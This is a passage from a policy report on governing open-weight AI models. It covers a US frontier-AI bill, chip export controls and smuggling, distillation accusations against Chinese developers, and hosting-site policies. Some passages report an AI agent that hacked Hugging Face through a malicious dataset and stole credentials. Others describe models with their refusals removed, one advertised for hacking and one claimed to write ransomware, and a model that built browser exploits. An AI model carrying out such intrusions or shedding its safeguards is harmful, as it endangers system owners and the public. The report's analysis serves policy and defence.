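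But the system would start slowly. If Congress had passed the bill on 1 January 2027, officials would have had until about the end of June to write the first rules. Large developers' safety plans would have been due in January 2028, and very large developers would have had a year to hire an inspector after the first suitable one was licensed. The wait for the first inspection could be several times as long as open-weight models need to match today's best closed ones.

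### Emergency orders and penalties

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making new findings. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington.

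An order would cover altered versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so it probably would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. An order would be most useful against open weights in the days before publication, but officials would have to know about the danger by then.

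Violating an emergency order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that failed to publish its safety plan for a year could owe $365 million. However, a developer might owe nothing for releasing a harmful model if it had filed every document correctly.

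The bill would also make this the government's only way to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. Companies disliked the sudden restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. If the government tried something similar on those grounds, the bill would give companies a formal process and a right to appeal.

### Who gets to make the rules

Pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, has caused more argument than the safety duties themselves. Trump's supporters tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 in July 2025. The administration then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal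 broadband money to states with "onerous" rules. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal policy already overrides some state AI laws.

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the freeze could override all three states' laws on frontier developers. Members of both parties opposed the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling pre-emption of state laws a "non-starter". Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Democrats who chair their party's House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as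 the basis for productive dialogue". Business software and technology trade groups supported the draft.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as negligence, so victims could still sue. Unlike the June draft, the July bill sets no end date for pre-emption. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". A freeze without an end date would be worse by that standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to Washington but keep deepfakes, fraud and children's safety with the states.

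On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would change this. Federal law would set a minimum, so states could keep stricter rules but not weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

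If Congress chose a weak standard, making it a floor would protect third parties better, because California or New York could still pass stricter laws. But companies would still face the differences between state laws that they hoped to remove. They would probably ask the courts to decide whether a state law that was stricter in one respect and looser in another counted as more protective.

### The Senate and the election

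Senators negotiated a separate bill that would go further than the House proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on congressional aides and others involved in the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

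A power to block release would matter more for open weights than anything in the FRONTIER Act except its emergency orders, because it could stop a dangerous model before anyone copied it. Much depends on details such as how much power the government would hold and who would run the tests. By mid-September, the negotiators had not settled these details or published a text.

The election on 3 November changed the prospects of both bills. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. John Thune and Ted Cruz, the two Republicans leading the Senate talks, will lose control of the Senate's agenda and its Commerce Committee when the new Congress meets in January. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that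 has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January.

Democrats have reasons to try. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters. A new bipartisan group of House members plans to write AI safety bills, and Liccardo says that both large developers and safety advocates already support audits and disclosure.

But the new majority can't pass a law by itself. Under the Senate's usual rules, the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill that made testing mandatory, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. States don't face these obstacles, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments.

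## Enforcing rules on models that have already been copied

A government can enforce a rule only against someone it can identify and punish, and a downloaded model may cross several borders before it harms anyone. The table traces a model's path from the chips used in training to the target of an attack.

| Stage | Whom a government can compel | Which government | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
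| Chip supply | Chip makers and exporters | Mainly the United States | Smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones |
| Training | The developer | The developer's home country | Developers in other countries |
| Publication | The developer, before release | Home country and any market it serves | Copies people have already saved |
| Hosting sites | The company that runs the site | Countries where it does business | Private copies and other sites |
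| Rented computing | Data-centre operators and their suppliers | The operator's own country; the United States through its chips | Small rentals |
| Modification | Known companies | Country where they work | Anonymous uploaders |
| Use | Businesses and identified offenders | Country of the user or the victim | Anonymous users and those abroad |
| Target | Software makers, DNA suppliers, social networks | Countries where they operate | Suppliers and systems without protection |

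### Chip exports and smuggling

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, supports these limits mainly because he fears authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for war and repression. He adds that the limits indirectly reduce misuse by criminals by hindering the training of models that American law can't reach.

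Smugglers still get many chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two calculations, one based on chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains and the other on sellers in China's grey market. Publicly alleged cases alone come to almost 300,000, though courts have yet to rule on most of them. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch allows for a detection rate from 10% to 80%.

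Trade records also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

A single developer needs only a small part of this supply. Moonshot reportedly had an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If each was as powerful as an H100, together they would equal 3% of Epoch's central estimate of smuggled computing power. Export controls can therefore greatly reduce China's total computing power and still leave enough for one company to train a leading model and publish it.

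American policy has also been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the main chip involved. If the sales had gone ahead, the chips could have supplied about as much computing power as all the smuggled chips in Epoch's central estimate.

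The controls don't cover chips that China designs and makes itself. Analysts expect these to take nearly 90% of the Chinese market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). But that market is short of chips, so a large share of it doesn't make China self-sufficient. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, would produce only 1–2% as much advanced computing power as the United States in 2026. American controls still matter, but they will matter less as Chinese production grows.

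### Rented computing

A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, moved to end this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from several other countries, including Russia and Iran. Suppliers have to ask who the data centre's customers are, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

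The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to do the 10²⁶ operations that American laws use as their threshold. A company can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between data centres, because the rule adds up the power of centres that share work. But the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which 750 chips could supply in about four months. So the rule should slow the training of leading models but have little effect on smaller ones.

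The rule does almost nothing about misuse, which takes far less computing. Kimi K3's weights would fit on eighteen chips, and the attempt to restore dangerous biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* took two chips for 17 hours. A criminal who rents a few chips is well below the limit, and the rule depends on where a company is based, regardless of what it plans to do.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had previously told companies that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. BIS had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to measure the effect.

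### Training on another company's answers

American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese ones, but the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* attributes these figures to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which names distillation as one of the main reasons the gap is so small. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can save a great deal of computing.

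Three American security agencies have made the most detailed accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they bought access through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

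Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. There is stronger evidence that Moonshot at least used Claude on a large scale. The same article reports that in February, Anthropic said it had linked more than 3.4 million interactions with Claude to Moonshot, many through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but it could see the traffic on its own servers.

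The US government can threaten Chinese companies with sanctions or cut them off from American technology, but it can't order them to stop, so American providers have to do the practical work. The three agencies advise them to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. An honest customer who came under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing why. None of these measures can protect a model that is already free to download, such as the smaller gpt-oss model, which the advisory lists among the models Moonshot distilled.

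Some evidence suggests that the pressure works. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible and that the new limits on rented chips could delay the launch until 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

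These accounts come from unnamed people, and a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame a foreign government. Z.AI also partly worked around the problem. In the same week, it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model and claims is as good as models about three or four times its size.

### Publication, and bans on using foreign models

A rule on publication has to take effect before release, because afterwards a single saved copy is enough to restore the model. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and a court orders all of them to delete the file. Even if each person independently had a 99.9% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would delete it would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. In practice, the court also wouldn't know who most of them were.

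A government could instead ban its own businesses from using a foreign model, as some American officials considered doing with Chinese ones. Amodei argues that such a ban would not stop criminals from using the model. A gang already committing fraud is unlikely to obey a rule on software. The ban would also have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. It might give Chinese developers slightly less reason to publish, since some release free models to win customers abroad, but they would still have customers in the rest of the world.

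Police can prosecute people who misuse a model if they can find them. That gets harder when the offender, the server and the victim are in three different countries, because police in the victim's country then need help from the other two.

### What hosting sites allow

Hosting sites are the last point at which one company can affect many downloads at once. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. But *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer, found that Hugging Face carried more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Many were still there in November.

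*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the investigation, describes how unevenly Hugging Face applied its policy. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised for offensive hacking. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different user's version came with a claim that it had passed tests in writing ransomware and programs that record a victim's typing.

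The policy's wording may explain some of this, because it concerns what a model is designed for, and a model that answers everything isn't designed for hacking in particular. An uploader could probably keep a file online by describing it more blandly, although the weights would be just as useful to an attacker. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face has argued that people should not treat "abliterated" as meaning "harmful", and there is some reported support for that view. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert, agrees that unrestricted models help professionals look for flaws but thinks the site should discuss its hosting policy. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wants ways to customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

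Instead of banning every modified model, lawmakers could require hosting sites to test popular uploads and check the identity of anyone who wants a version that refuses almost no requests. At the $500 that Tech Against Terrorism quotes for its benchmark, testing all 29,000 repositories it counted would cost about $14.5 million, and testing only the most downloaded would cost far less. An identity check would inconvenience researchers a little and deter some casual offenders, but it wouldn't stop someone from downloading a model under their own name and passing it on.

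Strict rules at one site can also lead users to move models to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A duty on hosting sites would therefore have to cover all the large ones, and users would still move some models to sites in other countries or to private file-sharing groups.

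Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, a service that lets people run models on its servers. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes tests by the non-profit AI Forensics in summer 2026. Researchers asked nine of the most popular image editors on Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so. They also set up a decoy editor that recorded requests without making images. It received 1,081 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, including about 50 that targeted a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces that the group audited checked the images they produced.

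Here the company can't claim that the model is out of its control, because it could filter requests and results like any other provider. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that legal duties should extend to companies that run models for others, which would cover services like this one and firms that rent out access to models stripped of their safeguards.

### Whether one country's rules help

If the level of risk depends on the least careful publisher, a strict law in one country achieves little while developers in another publish freely. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives the example of OpenAI, which delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

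But a delay can be useful. Suppose an American company plans to publish a strong hacking model in January and a Chinese company will publish an equally strong one in May. An American rule that stops the first release gives software companies four more months to use closed models to find and fix flaws in their software, and those fixes will remain in place after the Chinese model is released. A delay helps less against fake sexual images, because potential victims can do little with the extra time. In biology, four months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, though it may be long enough to improve the screening of DNA orders.

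Releasing models less often helps in a similar way. If a developer releases a free model every six months, and each is four months behind the best closed model at release, its latest free model is seven months behind on average. With one release a year, the average rises to ten months. Defenders gain those three months only if no other developer fills the gap, which is a demanding condition because at least six Chinese companies are training large models. Fewer releases also reduce the risk of a mistake. If each release has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such error is 46% over twelve releases and 26% over six.

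Rules adopted by one country can therefore delay public access to an ability, and the delay is most useful when defenders have planned how to use it. Preventing access permanently would require agreement among all the countries whose developers can produce the ability, of which the United States and China currently matter most.

### Cooperation between the United States and China

Biological weapons are the most promising subject for an agreement. Amodei thinks limited cooperation to prevent AI-assisted ones "may be possible because it is in China's interest too". A pandemic would spread to both countries whoever started it. Hacking is a less promising subject because each government may see an advantage in being able to attack the other's networks. Amodei is one executive, and his opinion doesn't commit either government.

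In a speech at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged his audience to take a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about the pace of AI, according to The Wire China. Chinese organisations, including Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, have begun to set their own red lines for dangers such as biological attacks. In the United States, Representative Liccardo's planned bill would let American and Chinese laboratories develop shared tests.

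The dispute over distillation makes a testing agreement between the United States and China harder to reach. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, and U.S. chip controls are meant to hold back the same Chinese companies whose help the United States would need with testing. An agreement limited to biology would avoid some of that conflict, since neither side would have to reveal how it trains its models or give up a commercial advantage. Each would still need a way to check that the other's developers were running the tests.

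### Defences that work whichever model an attacker used

Discussing Kimi K3 in *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, Semafor's technology editor argued that governments "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen their defences instead. Stronger defences protect people whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code will usually need to buy DNA from a company that makes it to order. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Özcan and colleagues call for more rigorous screening of this kind. It would catch a suspicious order even if the customer had planned everything on a private computer, but it wouldn't stop someone who found a pathogen in nature, stole a sample or made a chemical weapon. An attacker could also look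 for a supplier that doesn't screen. This weakest-link problem is easier to manage for DNA than for models, because there are far fewer DNA suppliers than people with a copy of a model, and inspectors can visit each supplier.

Faster software updates protect against a different set of attacks, such as the Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 built from published fixes. Software companies can give attackers less time by delivering each fix as soon as its details become public, and customers can help by installing updates automatically. Neither measure helps with old devices that no longer get updates, or with an employee who gives away a password.

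Organisations can also limit what an intruder does after getting in. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*, the July attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing. The agents then collected login credentials and moved between several groups of machines over a weekend. Repairing either weakness beforehand would have made entry harder. Credentials that worked on only one group of machines would have limited the damage even with both weaknesses in place. Özcan and colleagues want stricter security standards for power grids and other essential services, where much of the harm from a break-in would fall on the public.

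For fake sexual images, the equivalent defence is quick removal by social networks, which can take an image down without knowing which model made it. Some people will still see the image before it is removed, and removal doesn't reach copies on private devices or in encrypted groups.
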